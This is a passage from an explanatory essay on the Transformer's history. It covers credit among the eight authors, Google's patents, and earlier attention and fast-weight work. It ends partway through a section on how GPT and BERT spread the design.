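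The researchers then quickly added, removed and replaced parts to see which ones helped. Jones told the NVIDIA audience that they had begun removing parts, expecting worse results, but that "to our surprise it started getting better." Shazeer similarly told the Financial Times that the idea worked better without the extras they had tried to add. In the published experiments, however, none of the smaller or simpler variants beat the base model on BLEU. These results are consistent with Jones's account if he was describing an earlier, more complicated model, and the published design was what remained after the team had removed everything that didn't help.

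The submission deadline for the NeurIPS conference was 19 May 2017. According to *Meet the $4 Billion AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), the researchers experimented for five months before writing up their findings. Jones suggested the title, after the Beatles' "All You Need Is Love", a couple of nights before the deadline. Parmar says that the English-French results came in about five minutes before submission. Her account is consistent with the differences in the English-French score between versions of the paper. In the conference's record, Vaswani and colleagues give 41.1 BLEU in the abstract, which matches neither of the two scores in the later version.

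### The footnote

Shazeer was surprised to see his name first on an early draft. Machine learning papers usually list the main contributor first. The group abandoned that convention, marked every name with an asterisk, and added a note that begins "Equal contribution. Listing order is random." The rest of the note describes what each person did. The table shows these contributions alongside each person's place in the paper's author list and in the inventor list on Google's later patent.

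| Researcher | Contribution according to the 2017 footnote | Place in paper | Place on patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | With Polosukhin, designed and implemented the first Transformer models; "crucially involved in every aspect of this work" | 1 | 8 |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position encoding that needs no parameters; "the other person involved in nearly every detail" | 2 | 1 |
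| Niki Parmar | Designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated "countless" model variants in both codebases | 3 | 6 |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to evaluate the idea | 4 | 4 |
| Llion Jones | Experimented with model variants; responsible for the first codebase, efficient inference and visualisations | 5 | 5 |
| Aidan Gomez | With Kaiser, designed parts of the tensor2tensor software and implemented it | 6 | 2 |
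| Łukasz Kaiser | With Gomez, designed parts of the tensor2tensor software and implemented it | 7 | 3 |
| Illia Polosukhin | With Vaswani, designed and implemented the first Transformer models | 8 | 7 |

The code library Tensor2tensor replaced the team's first codebase, "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research", according to the footnote.

The contribution note in "Attention Is All You Need" is the best single piece of evidence about who did what. The eight researchers published it together within weeks of finishing the work, before anyone had a fortune or a reputation that depended on it. But people who have to agree on a text tend to be generous to each other, and "equal" was a decision about how to share credit rather than a measure of the work. The note's descriptions are also uneven, with only Vaswani and Shazeer involved in nearly everything and Polosukhin's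 contribution limited to the first models.

"Attention Is All You Need" thanks Nal Kalchbrenner and Stephan Gouws in its acknowledgements for comments, corrections and "inspiration". Kalchbrenner was lead author on the paper introducing ByteNet, a convolutional translation system that the Transformer outperformed.

### Who deserves the most credit?

Researchers cite a paper by its first author, so the Transformer paper is known as "Vaswani et al.", and NVIDIA captioned a photograph from its panel "lead author Ashish Vaswani". If the order was random, we can't infer his share of the work from his position. The early draft with Shazeer's name first is slightly more informative, since someone on the team may have ranked the contributions that way at the time, but Shazeer doesn't say who chose that order. The patent also lists Shazeer first, but Gomez, the intern, is second and Vaswani is last,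 so its order isn't an obvious ranking either.

Uszkoreit has the strongest claim to the idea of building a translation model on self-attention alone. The footnote and the interviews support this, and the 2016 paper shows that he was working on attention without recurrence a year earlier. His claim is limited to proposing the approach at Google and persuading others to try it, because other researchers had already used self-attention in various forms. If the Financial Times feature is right about the three groups, some of his eventual co-authors were also working on self-attention independently of him.

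An idea is worth less until someone makes it work, though, and Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models, which showed that a network without recurrence could translate respectably. If they had failed, Shazeer would have had nothing to overhear. Polosukhin left before the largest improvements, whereas Vaswani stayed throughout, so the footnote's stronger wording about Vaswani seems fair.

The case for Shazeer is based on his specific inventions and on a jump in quality that his colleagues remember. The inventions are well documented. Scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention are central to the design, and the strongest open-weight models still use forms of both. How much they improved the results in 2017 is less clear. In the published experiments, using several heads added less than one BLEU point and his position encoding added almost nothing, while the scaling wasn't tested.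 Much of the jump may therefore have come from implementation and tuning. Shazeer was well placed to do that work too, since he was the lead author of the paper on MoE, the best single rival model in the Transformer paper's comparison.

The 2017 footnote credits tensor2tensor, the work of Kaiser and Gomez, with greatly improving results, and doesn't mention a rewrite by Shazeer. In the interviews, the rewrite is the turning point and tensor2tensor hardly comes up. Both could be true if Shazeer wrote his version within tensor2tensor. His questions to Kaiser hint that he did, but the published accounts don't settle it. People also tend to leave infrastructure out of stories told years later, because a chance meeting in a corridor is easier to remember than weeks of work on a code library. Parmar's and Jones's many experiments probably get too little attention for the same reason. If the final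 design came from removing whatever didn't help, the people who ran the tests helped design it.

Interviews are useful for things a paper leaves out, such as the plateau, the order in which people arrived and the ideas that failed. They are most convincing when someone credits a colleague, as Uszkoreit does when he calls Shazeer's arrival critical, or Jones when he calls Shazeer "a wizard". They are poor evidence of how much each person contributed. No one has given BLEU scores for the model before and after the rewrite, and agreement between the 2023 and 2024 accounts isn't independent confirmation, because journalists interviewed the same people, who had already told the story many times. Dated drafts and the change history of the first codebase would be better evidence of who wrote what.

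On the present evidence, the Transformer has no single inventor. Uszkoreit has the best claim to having started it, and Shazeer to having given attention its final form.

### Google's patents

Google filed a provisional patent application for the Transformer on 23 May 2017, four days after the conference deadline and about three weeks before the paper became public. The patent office granted US patent 10,719,764, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), on 21 July 2020. The patent belongs to Google and names all eight researchers as inventors. Under US law, an inventor must have contributed to the conception of at least one claim, and writing code to someone else's design isn't enough. Google therefore took the formal position that all eight helped to conceive the invention, but the patent doesn't specify who contributed to which claim.

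Many people believe that the patent covers only models with both an encoder and a decoder, which would exclude the GPT models. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* takes this view. It matches the patent's abstract, which describes an encoder with self-attention, but the claims define what a patent protects, and the first claim here is broader. It covers a system with a decoder that

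- receives a representation of each item in an input sequence,
- produces the output step by step, and
- applies self-attention to the preceding output positions, using queries, keys and values.

The claim doesn't list an encoder network. Only the seventh claim adds attention from the decoder to encoded inputs. A court would have to decide whether the prompt given to a GPT-style model counts as an "input sequence" that the decoder receives in the required form. The wording leaves more room to argue that it does than the common view suggests.

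The patent's narrower claims add position embeddings, feed-forward layers, residual connections with layer normalisation, and several attention operations in parallel, none of which the broadest claim requires. The broadest claim is closer to Uszkoreit's original proposal than to Shazeer's refinements, but this is weak evidence of who contributed most, because lawyers usually write the first claim as broadly as they can. The examiner cited earlier research on self-attention, but the patent office still granted the patent.

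Google also sought separate patent protection for models without an encoder. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020) lists seven inventors, including only two of the eight, Shazeer and Kaiser. The original patent family has also kept growing. Canada issued a related patent in October 2023 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023), and Google filed another US application under the original title in January 2024 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024).

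Google doesn't appear to have sued anyone over these patents, even though its main competitors have built their products on the Transformer. According to one account from 2024, it filed them for defence, so that it would have patents to respond with if another company sued. Google hasn't disowned them. In a post on patent policy, its general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado (2025), wrote that the company's patents include "some of the seminal inventions in the field" of generative AI.

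Other patent owners have been quicker to sue. In November 2026 a Texas technology company sued Anthropic over a set of patents on attention (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has filed three patent suits against Microsoft and Amazon since May 2026, and Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*, reports that lawyers predict more such cases. Google's US patents on the Transformer should last until about May 2038, twenty years after the first full application, if it keeps paying the fees.

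## Did others have the idea before Google?

Two groups outside Google have a claim to ideas at the core of the Transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, working in Montreal, published attention for translation in 2014. Hardly anyone disputes their claim, and Vaswani and colleagues cite their work. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the two inventors of the LSTM, says he published the first kind of Transformer in Munich in 1991. His claim rests on sound mathematics, but people disagree about how much follows from it.

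### Attention in Montreal

In the earlier encoder-decoders, the decoder worked from a single summary of the source sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the encoder's state at every word instead. They used two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards, and joined their states at word $j$ into a vector $h_j$ of 2,000 numbers that describes the word in its context. Before writing word $i$ of the translation, the decoder compares its own latest state $s_{i-1}$ with each of these vectors:

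$$e_{ij} = v^{T}\tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

Here $v$, $W$ and $U$ are learned parameters, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The decoder uses a new weighted average $c_i$ for each word it outputs, instead of the fixed summary. The name "additive attention" comes from the sum inside the tanh. In the Transformer's terms, $s_{i-1}$ is the query, and $h_j$ is both key and value.

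The model learns which words correspond without being given the matches. A small change in a score $e_{ij}$ changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can train the scores along with the rest of the network. Spreading the weight over several words also helps with translation. To turn "the man" into "l'homme", a system has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the choice depends on the noun. If it linked each French word to exactly one English word, it would have to choose the article from "the" alone. Bahdanau and colleagues show that their model used both words and chose correctly.

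They trained each model twice on English-French data, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, and compared the results with Moses, an older statistical system that translates phrase by phrase. The second column of scores leaves out sentences with words outside the models' 30,000-word vocabularies.

| Model | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
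|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Fixed vector | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. The model with attention was trained on only 2.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.5 for the model without attention, in about the same number of hours. Moses still scored well ahead on the full test set, mostly because of the unknown words.

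Part of the gain could come from a better encoder, because the attention model read the sentence in both directions and the fixed-vector model read it in only one. Bahdanau and colleagues didn't test a two-way encoder without attention. But the fixed-vector model's scores dropped sharply as sentences got longer, while the scores of the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words held up even beyond that length. That is what one would expect if attention had removed the bottleneck.

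### How it came about

In December 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he had always found it a little surprising that "Attention Is All You Need" gets about a hundred times more attention than the paper that introduced attention. He had asked Bahdanau for the story and published the emailed reply, which Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* quotes and summarises.

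Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's lab, trying to get around the fixed vector. Inspired by Alex Graves's earlier work on speech, he first planned to move two "cursors" through the source and the translation, but this was too complicated to finish during the internship. A simpler version that moved both cursors in step worked, though he found it inelegant. Then he remembered how his eyes went back and forth between the two texts when he did translation exercises in English at school, and thought that the decoder could learn where to look in the source. This worked on the first try. The group, whose model ran on one GPU, hurried to publish because they knew that Sutskever's team at Google was ahead with a large LSTM on eight.

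Bahdanau called the model RNNsearch. In an email ten years later, he recalled that Bengio added the word "attention" to the conclusion in one of the final passes. The word is in the description of the decoder, on the fourth page, and not in the conclusion. The error is minor, but it is a reason to be careful with other details in the email.

The word "attention" wasn't new in 2014 either. Bengio told Turing Post that he already knew of neural networks that attended to parts of an image, such as a 2010 model by Larochelle and Hinton, and of much older work on attention in cognitive science.

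According to Bahdanau, Bengio's lab came up with the idea of a weighted average whose weights depend on the data. He says this happened independently of two similar projects, Neural Turing Machines and Memory Networks. Graves and colleagues at DeepMind built the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads from and writes to an external memory using soft weights. Weston and colleagues at Facebook built Memory Networks, which store sentences and look up the relevant ones to answer a question. Both papers came out in October 2014, a month after the paper from Bengio's lab, so the dates fit Bahdanau's account.

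In the 2014 paper, Bahdanau and colleagues also credit Graves, who in 2013 had trained a network to produce handwriting from typed text, using a soft window that slid along the characters. The window could only move forwards. That suits handwriting, but a translator often has to take words out of order, as when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne".

The arithmetic goes back further still. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) traces it to a method that Nadaraya and Watson published separately in 1964 for estimating an unknown quantity from known examples:

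$$\hat{y} = w_1y_1 + \dots + w_ny_n, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(x,x_i)}{K(x,x_1)+\dots+K(x,x_n)}$$

To estimate the price of a house, for example, a statistician averages the prices $y_i$ of other houses, weighting each by a function $K$ that measures how similar the two houses are. If $K$ is the exponential of a dot product, this is the Transformer's attention formula, apart from the scaling. The statistician chooses the features of a house and the form of $K$ beforehand, whereas Bahdanau's network learned what to compare and how to compare it.

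A recent survey, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), still credits Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio with the first attention mechanism. That's a little generous, given Graves's earlier handwriting model. But they do seem to have been the first to let a translation model attend to any part of the source, and theirs is the version others built on.

### From Montreal to the Transformer

Other researchers soon changed Bahdanau's design in ways that brought it closer to the Transformer. In 2015 Luong and colleagues at Stanford tried scoring matches with a dot product instead of the small network. Vaswani and colleagues describe dot-product attention as identical to their own except for the scaling factor. In 2016 Cheng and colleagues in Edinburgh let an LSTM attend to the earlier words of the text it was reading, which is self-attention, though still inside a recurrent network. Parikh and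 colleagues dropped the recurrence that same year, but their model only classified pairs of sentences.

A later type of memory network, from 2015, may have come closest. It used attention to look up stored vectors several times in a row, without running an RNN over the text, and did well at answering simple questions and predicting the next word. But it didn't turn one sequence into another the way a translation system does.

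Vaswani and colleagues mention most of this work and don't claim to have invented attention or self-attention. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, the Transformer is the first "transduction" model (one that turns one sequence into another) to rely entirely on self-attention, without recurrent networks or convolution. In this carefully worded claim, "transduction" excludes Parikh's classifier and probably the memory networks, and "entirely" excludes Bahdanau's and Cheng's models. Nobody has produced an earlier system that meets all the conditions.

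Bahdanau told Karpathy that he had lacked the foresight to see attention as the core operation for building representations, and had used it only to connect two recurrent neural networks (RNNs). When he saw the Transformer paper, he told his labmates that "RNNs are dead".

### The fast weight programmer of 1991

Schmidhuber's claim concerns a technical report he published at the Technical University of Munich on 26 March 1991. An ordinary network's parameters are slow weights, which stay fixed after training. Fast weights are temporary and change with the input. In Schmidhuber's design, a network with slow weights updates the fast weights of a second network as it reads a sequence. This gives the system far more short-term memory, because a recurrent network with 1,000 units has a state of only 1,000 numbers, while each of the million possible connections between those units can also hold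 a number.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, restate the version that matters here. For each input vector $x_t$, the system computes

$$a_t = A x_t, \qquad b_t = B x_t, \qquad W_t = \sigma\left(W_{t-1} + a_t b_t^{T}\right), \qquad y_t = W_t x_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are the slow weights, which gradient descent trains. Multiplying the column $a_t$ by the row $b_t^{T}$ gives a matrix, called an outer product, whose entries are the products of each number in $a_t$ with each number in $b_t$. The system adds this matrix to the fast weights $W$, applies a function $\sigma$ to the result, and then uses the updated $W$ to process the input. In today's terms, $b_t$ is a key and $a_t$ is the value stored under it.

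To get from the Transformer's attention to this system, take out the softmax, so that each value counts in proportion to the raw dot product of its key with the query. Then regroup the multiplication:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{T}q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Big)q = Wq$$

The expression on the right is linear attention, in which each token adds its own $v_i k_i^{T}$ to a single running matrix. The two sides are always equal.

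The keys, values and query from the earlier worked example can illustrate this. The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, so the left side is $4\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1) + 0\,(1,1) = (4,2)$. For the right side, add up the three outer products:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\1&-1&0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&1\\2&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

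Multiplying $W$ by the query gives (4, 2) again.

The 1991 system differed from a linear Transformer in two small ways. It had no separate query and used the input $x_t$ itself to read the memory. The match is also exact only if $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged, because otherwise the matrix is no longer a simple sum. Schlag and colleagues mention both differences, and neither seems to me an important objection, since the 1991 system already had the operation at the centre of a linear Transformer.

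### What the equivalence leaves out

The 2017 Transformer does have a softmax, which changes the results. With the query (0, 1, 0, 0), the three dot products are 1, 1 and −1. Without a softmax, the third value is subtracted from the sum of the other two, and the output is (0, 0). With the softmax and the usual scaling, the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the output is (0.58, 0.58).

Linear Transformers, which Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, restore some of this. They replace the exponential of $k\cdot q$ with a product $\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$, where $\phi$ is a function that makes all the entries positive, and divide by the sum of the weights. The regrouping still works because the model can keep a running sum of the $\phi(k)$ alongside the matrix. The exponential would need a $\phi$ with infinitely many entries, so no matrix of fixed size can reproduce ordinary attention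 exactly.

A fixed-size matrix also fills up. Schlag and colleagues point out that stored values interfere with each other unless their keys are at right angles, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. With keys of 64 numbers, as in the 2017 base model, that means 64 clean associations per head. Schlag and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, an earlier form of the correcting update in Kimi Delta Attention:

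$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}$$

The model chooses $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the new value overwrites the old one.

One can extend the idea of fast weights to softmax attention as well. *Mixture-of-Top-k Attention* (2026) treats full attention as a two-layer network with temporary weights, where the keys form the first layer and the values the second. The network gets one unit wider with every token. This supports Schmidhuber's view that fast weights are a useful way to understand Transformers in general, but it doesn't show that he invented full attention in 1991, because his system wrote to a matrix of fixed size.

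Much else was missing too:

| | 1991 fast weight programmer | 2017 Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | Learned | Learned |
| Query | The input itself | Learned |
| Softmax and scaling | No | Yes |
| Memory | Matrix of fixed size | All keys and values |
| Attention heads | One memory matrix | Eight or more per sublayer |
| Depth | No deep stack of attention layers | Six layers in each half |
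| Large-scale translation tests | No | Up to 36 million sentence pairs |

### Schmidhuber's case

Schmidhuber's wording has become bolder over time. The 2021 paper presents linear Transformers as fast weight programmers. In *Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2019), an essay he revised in 2025 and 2026, he calls the 1991 system "the first Transformer variant" and an "unnormalized linear Transformer". *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), a statement he published in June 2026 with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI, describes the 1991 system as the first kind of Transformer and the predecessor of Google's.

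*Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) treats linear Transformers as one example of fast weight programmers, a broader class of systems in which one network programs another. A fast weight programmer isn't necessarily a Transformer, even though a Transformer's attention layer can be one, because a Transformer also has a particular arrangement of heads, layers and feed-forward networks.

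Schmidhuber defends the missing softmax by saying that the system had to be efficient. Computing was about a million times more expensive in 1991 than in 2022, and he says no journal would have accepted a network whose computation grew with the square of the input length. That is a good reason not to have built the 2017 design, but it doesn't show that he had thought of it. He can also point out that developers have returned to linear attention for long texts. However, they mostly combine it with ordinary attention, which suggests that the softmax is still worth the extra computation.

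He also says that he used the language of attention first, and he has a point. Schlag and colleagues quote the phrase "internal spotlights of attention" from his 1993 paper on a recurrent version of the system. Turing Post concludes that he didn't come up with the term, but he had used it for a related mechanism two decades before Bengio added it to the Montreal paper, even if neither of them was the first to borrow it from psychology.

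In *Five Months in Munich*, the newsletter writer akmaier replied to the June 2026 statement, granting the mathematical ancestry but listing what Google added, including multiple heads, a training recipe and matrix shapes that suit the hardware. akmaier also cites Schmidhuber's own rule that the inventor of a method deserves credit for inventing it and the populariser only for popularising it. The rule is reasonable, but it applies only if both people made the same thing. Google did more than popularise the 1991 system, because the Transformer has a different attention operation and many parts the earlier system lacked.

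The same rule can also put the date before 1991. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had been storing associations as sums of outer products since the 1960s and 1970s, and that von der Malsburg had proposed fast-changing weights in 1981. They argue that the 1991 system was new because it learned its own keys and values by gradient descent, while the older ones followed fixed rules. That's a fair argument, but if learning the keys and values was enough to make the 1991 system a new invention, the changes made in 2017 should count as well.

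Schmidhuber (2022) is writing about his own work in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*. He accepts that this may look like a conflict of interest but considers it his duty to record what he knows. His personal interest matters little for the equations, which are easy to check, but it matters more for the choice of a name like "first Transformer variant", which nobody used in 1991.

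### Did the 1991 work influence Google?

Vaswani and colleagues cite the LSTM paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, but not his 1991 report. That alone doesn't prove they were unaware of it. They could have heard of the idea through, for example, *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, which Ba, Hinton and colleagues released in October 2016, eight months before the Transformer paper. It linked fast weights to attention and cited Schmidhuber's 1993 paper. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba, Hinton and colleagues with showing that attention without normalisation is equivalent to the fast weight programmers of the 1990s. Hinton worked part-time at Google Brain, and the Transformer uses layer normalisation, which he and Ba had helped to develop.

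This shows only that influence was possible. No draft, email or interview made public so far connects the 1991 report to the Transformer. The documented history can be explained without it, because dot-product scoring, self-attention and attention without recurrence had all appeared in work that built on the Montreal paper. Turing Post found no evidence that Schmidhuber had influenced that paper, and Bahdanau doesn't mention him in his account.

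Researchers are supposed to look for earlier work, so a missing citation can be a fault even when the earlier work had no influence. The link between fast weights and attention had been published by 2017, and a sentence about it would have been appropriate. Leaving out Bahdanau, whose mechanism is far closer to the Transformer's, would have been a much more serious omission.

### Three meanings of "invented"

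Much of the dispute arises because people use the same word for stating an idea first, rediscovering it independently, and building the first system in which it works at scale. Whether others had the idea before Google also depends on which idea is meant.

| Idea | First statement | Later independent or separate development | Working at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by similarity | Nadaraya and Watson, 1964 | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014, with learned weights | Google's translation system GNMT, 2016 |
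| Linear attention with learned keys and values | Schmidhuber, 1991 | Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2020, starting from the Transformer | Large hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 |
| Sequence-to-sequence model built on self-attention alone | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | None known | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 |

Schmidhuber has a strong claim to describing linear attention first, and papers on linear Transformers should cite him for it, but his claim to the Transformer as a whole is weak. The Montreal group has the best claim to the form of attention that Google started from. The Google researchers have the best claim to discovering that a translation model needs little besides attention.

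Bahdanau told Karpathy that he thinks attention was inevitable once GPUs were fast enough. Three similar mechanisms appeared in September and October 2014, which makes that easy to believe. It's harder to call the Transformer inevitable, because attention had been available for almost three years before anyone built a translation system without recurrence or convolution.

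## How did the Transformer spread beyond translation?

Within sixteen months of the Transformer paper, researchers had found that many tasks need only one of the model's two halves, the encoder or the decoder. OpenAI built its GPT models from decoders, which can continue a text without an encoder. Google built BERT, the model it put into its search engine, from an encoder, which can classify a text without a decoder.

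| Model | Date | Part used | Layers | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Decoder | 12 | 117 million | Over 7,000 unpublished books |
| BERT (large version) | October 2018 | Encoder | 24 | 340 million | Books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Decoder | 48 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Decoder | 96 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |

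### Writing Wikipedia without an encoder

The decoder-only model that OpenAI adopted came from Google. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), including Shazeer and Kaiser, trained models to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the sources it cites and from Google search results. The search results had a median length of about 49,000 words per article, far too much for a Transformer of the time. A simple program therefore ranked the paragraphs by how well their words matched the article's title, and the model processed only the beginning of the ranked text.

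Liu and colleagues dropped the encoder and joined the source text $m$ and the article $y$ into a single sequence, with a separator token $\delta$ between them:

$$(m_1,\dots,m_n,\;\delta,\;y_1,\dots,y_\eta)$$

The model learns this sequence by ordinary next-token prediction. Given the source text and the separator, it generates a new article by continuing the sequence. Self-attention lets every word of the article draw on the sources directly, so the model doesn't need a separate encoder to process them. Dropping the encoder removes almost half the parameters. Liu and colleagues suspected that an encoder and a decoder learn much of the same material when the input and output are in the same language.

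They scored the articles with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the real article's wording the output reproduces in the same order.

| Model | Source tokens read | Loss | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder with attention | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
| Transformer decoder | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
| Decoder with cheaper attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |
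| The same with 256 experts | 7,500 | 1.90 | 38.8 |

The plain decoder read eight times as much source text as the encoder-decoder and still got a slightly lower ROUGE-L, so these scores don't show that it was better on equal terms. Its advantage was that it could learn from longer inputs. The encoder-decoder did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens and failed to learn with 2,000, whereas the decoder kept improving up to 4,000, at which point the GPU ran out of memory. To handle longer inputs, Liu and colleagues alternated layers that attend only within blocks of 256 tokens with layers that merge every three keys and values into one. The LSTM had two layers of 128 units each, so its poor score is weak evidence about LSTMs in general.

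Some of the models also learned to translate names, such as "Rohit Viswanath" into Hindi, without being trained to. Another model, given only the title "Wings Over Kansas", which is the name of an aviation website, described a music album in one sample, a 1965 show in another and a 2010 film in a third.

### GPT-1

Ilya Sutskever, who had built the LSTM translation system at Google in 2014, was by then chief scientist of OpenAI. He told The Atlantic that when the Transformer paper came out, his reaction was "That is the thing" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *How Google gave the key breakthrough technology for ChatGPT to OpenAI*, 2023). According to Wired's 2024 history of the paper, Sutskever suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on the idea.

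The result was GPT-1, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented in June 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They cite Liu and colleagues for the decoder. They also joined separate inputs into one sequence with a delimiter, much as Liu and colleagues had done, but credit that technique to earlier work on comparing sentences. They don't state the number of parameters, but Ericsson (2022), in a summary with the same title, gives 117 million, which fits the published dimensions.

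GPT-1 wasn't meant to be a chatbot. Radford and colleagues wanted to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions with few hand-labelled examples. They first trained the model to predict the next token in books, which contain long stretches of connected text. Then they added one small output layer and trained the whole network on each task, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{text}}$$

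The second term kept the model predicting text while it learned the task. One task was determining whether one sentence follows from another. The model received both sentences with a delimiter between them, and the new layer turned the model's final vector into probabilities for "follows", "contradicts" and "neither".

GPT-1 achieved the best results yet on 9 of 12 datasets. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it raised accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5%. On one of the smaller datasets, it scored 56.0%, while an earlier LSTM-based system had scored 61.7%.

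Radford and colleagues also measured how much pretraining and the Transformer each contributed. The full system averaged 74.7 across eight tasks. It averaged 69.1 with an LSTM in place of the Transformer, and 59.9 with a Transformer but no pretraining. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of network. It wasn't new, since others had already pretrained LSTMs on text and then fine-tuned them. The LSTM had one layer and the Transformer had twelve, so the 5.6-point gap may overstate the benefit of the Transformer's design.

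The experiment that mattered most for later work tested the model without fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Performance on such tests rose steadily during pretraining, so the model was learning parts of these tasks just by predicting text.

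### BERT and Google Search

Four months later, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released BERT, which kept the encoder and dropped the decoder. Unlike GPT-1, which could use only the words to the left of each position, BERT could use the words on both sides, which helps when a word's meaning depends on what follows it. Next-token prediction doesn't work for such a model because its input already includes the next token. Devlin and colleagues instead selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text.

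BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. BERT was larger and had more training text, but Devlin and colleagues also tested the effect of reading direction by itself. On a test of finding the answer to a question within a passage, a model that read in both directions scored 87.9, compared with 77.8 for one that read only from left to right.

In October 2019 Google began using BERT for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google gave the example of a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the US needs a visa. The older system did not account for the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Shazeer says that BERT pleasantly surprised him because one could use a lot of computation to train a model once, then reuse it for many problems with little further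 computation.

BERT suited a search company very well, but it was poorly suited to conversation because it had learned to fill gaps in finished text rather than write new text, as a chatbot must.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

With GPT-2, OpenAI kept the decoder, moved the layer normalisation to the start of each sublayer, and trained a model about thirteen times the size of GPT-1 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. This time the researchers focused on what the model could do without fine-tuning. It achieved the best results yet on seven of eight language modelling tests without training on any of them.

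GPT-2 could even translate a little. Given a few example translations in its prompt, it scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English. That is a poor score for a translation system, but OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but had nearly the same design, except that some of its layers used a sparse form of attention. It learned tasks from examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Given 64 sample questions and answers, it correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test without looking anything up. It was trained mostly on English and was much better at translating into English than into French. From French to English it scored 39.2 BLEU, above the 35.0 of the best specialised system that OpenAI listed, but from English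 to French it scored 32.6, far below the best system's 45.6. GPT-3 was still awkward to use as an assistant.

### Why the design suited scaling

The Transformer has no running state to update one token at a time, so it could make full use of parallel chips, including GPUs and the TPUs that Google designed for neural networks. Each GPT-1 training step processed 64 sequences of 512 tokens, making 32,768 next-token predictions at once.

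Next-token prediction also needs no labels, so OpenAI could easily add training text from almost anywhere. A decoder-only model learns from every token in that text, whereas BERT learns only from the 15% selected for prediction.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how much a larger model helps. With enough data and training, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$, leaving out the embeddings:

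$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

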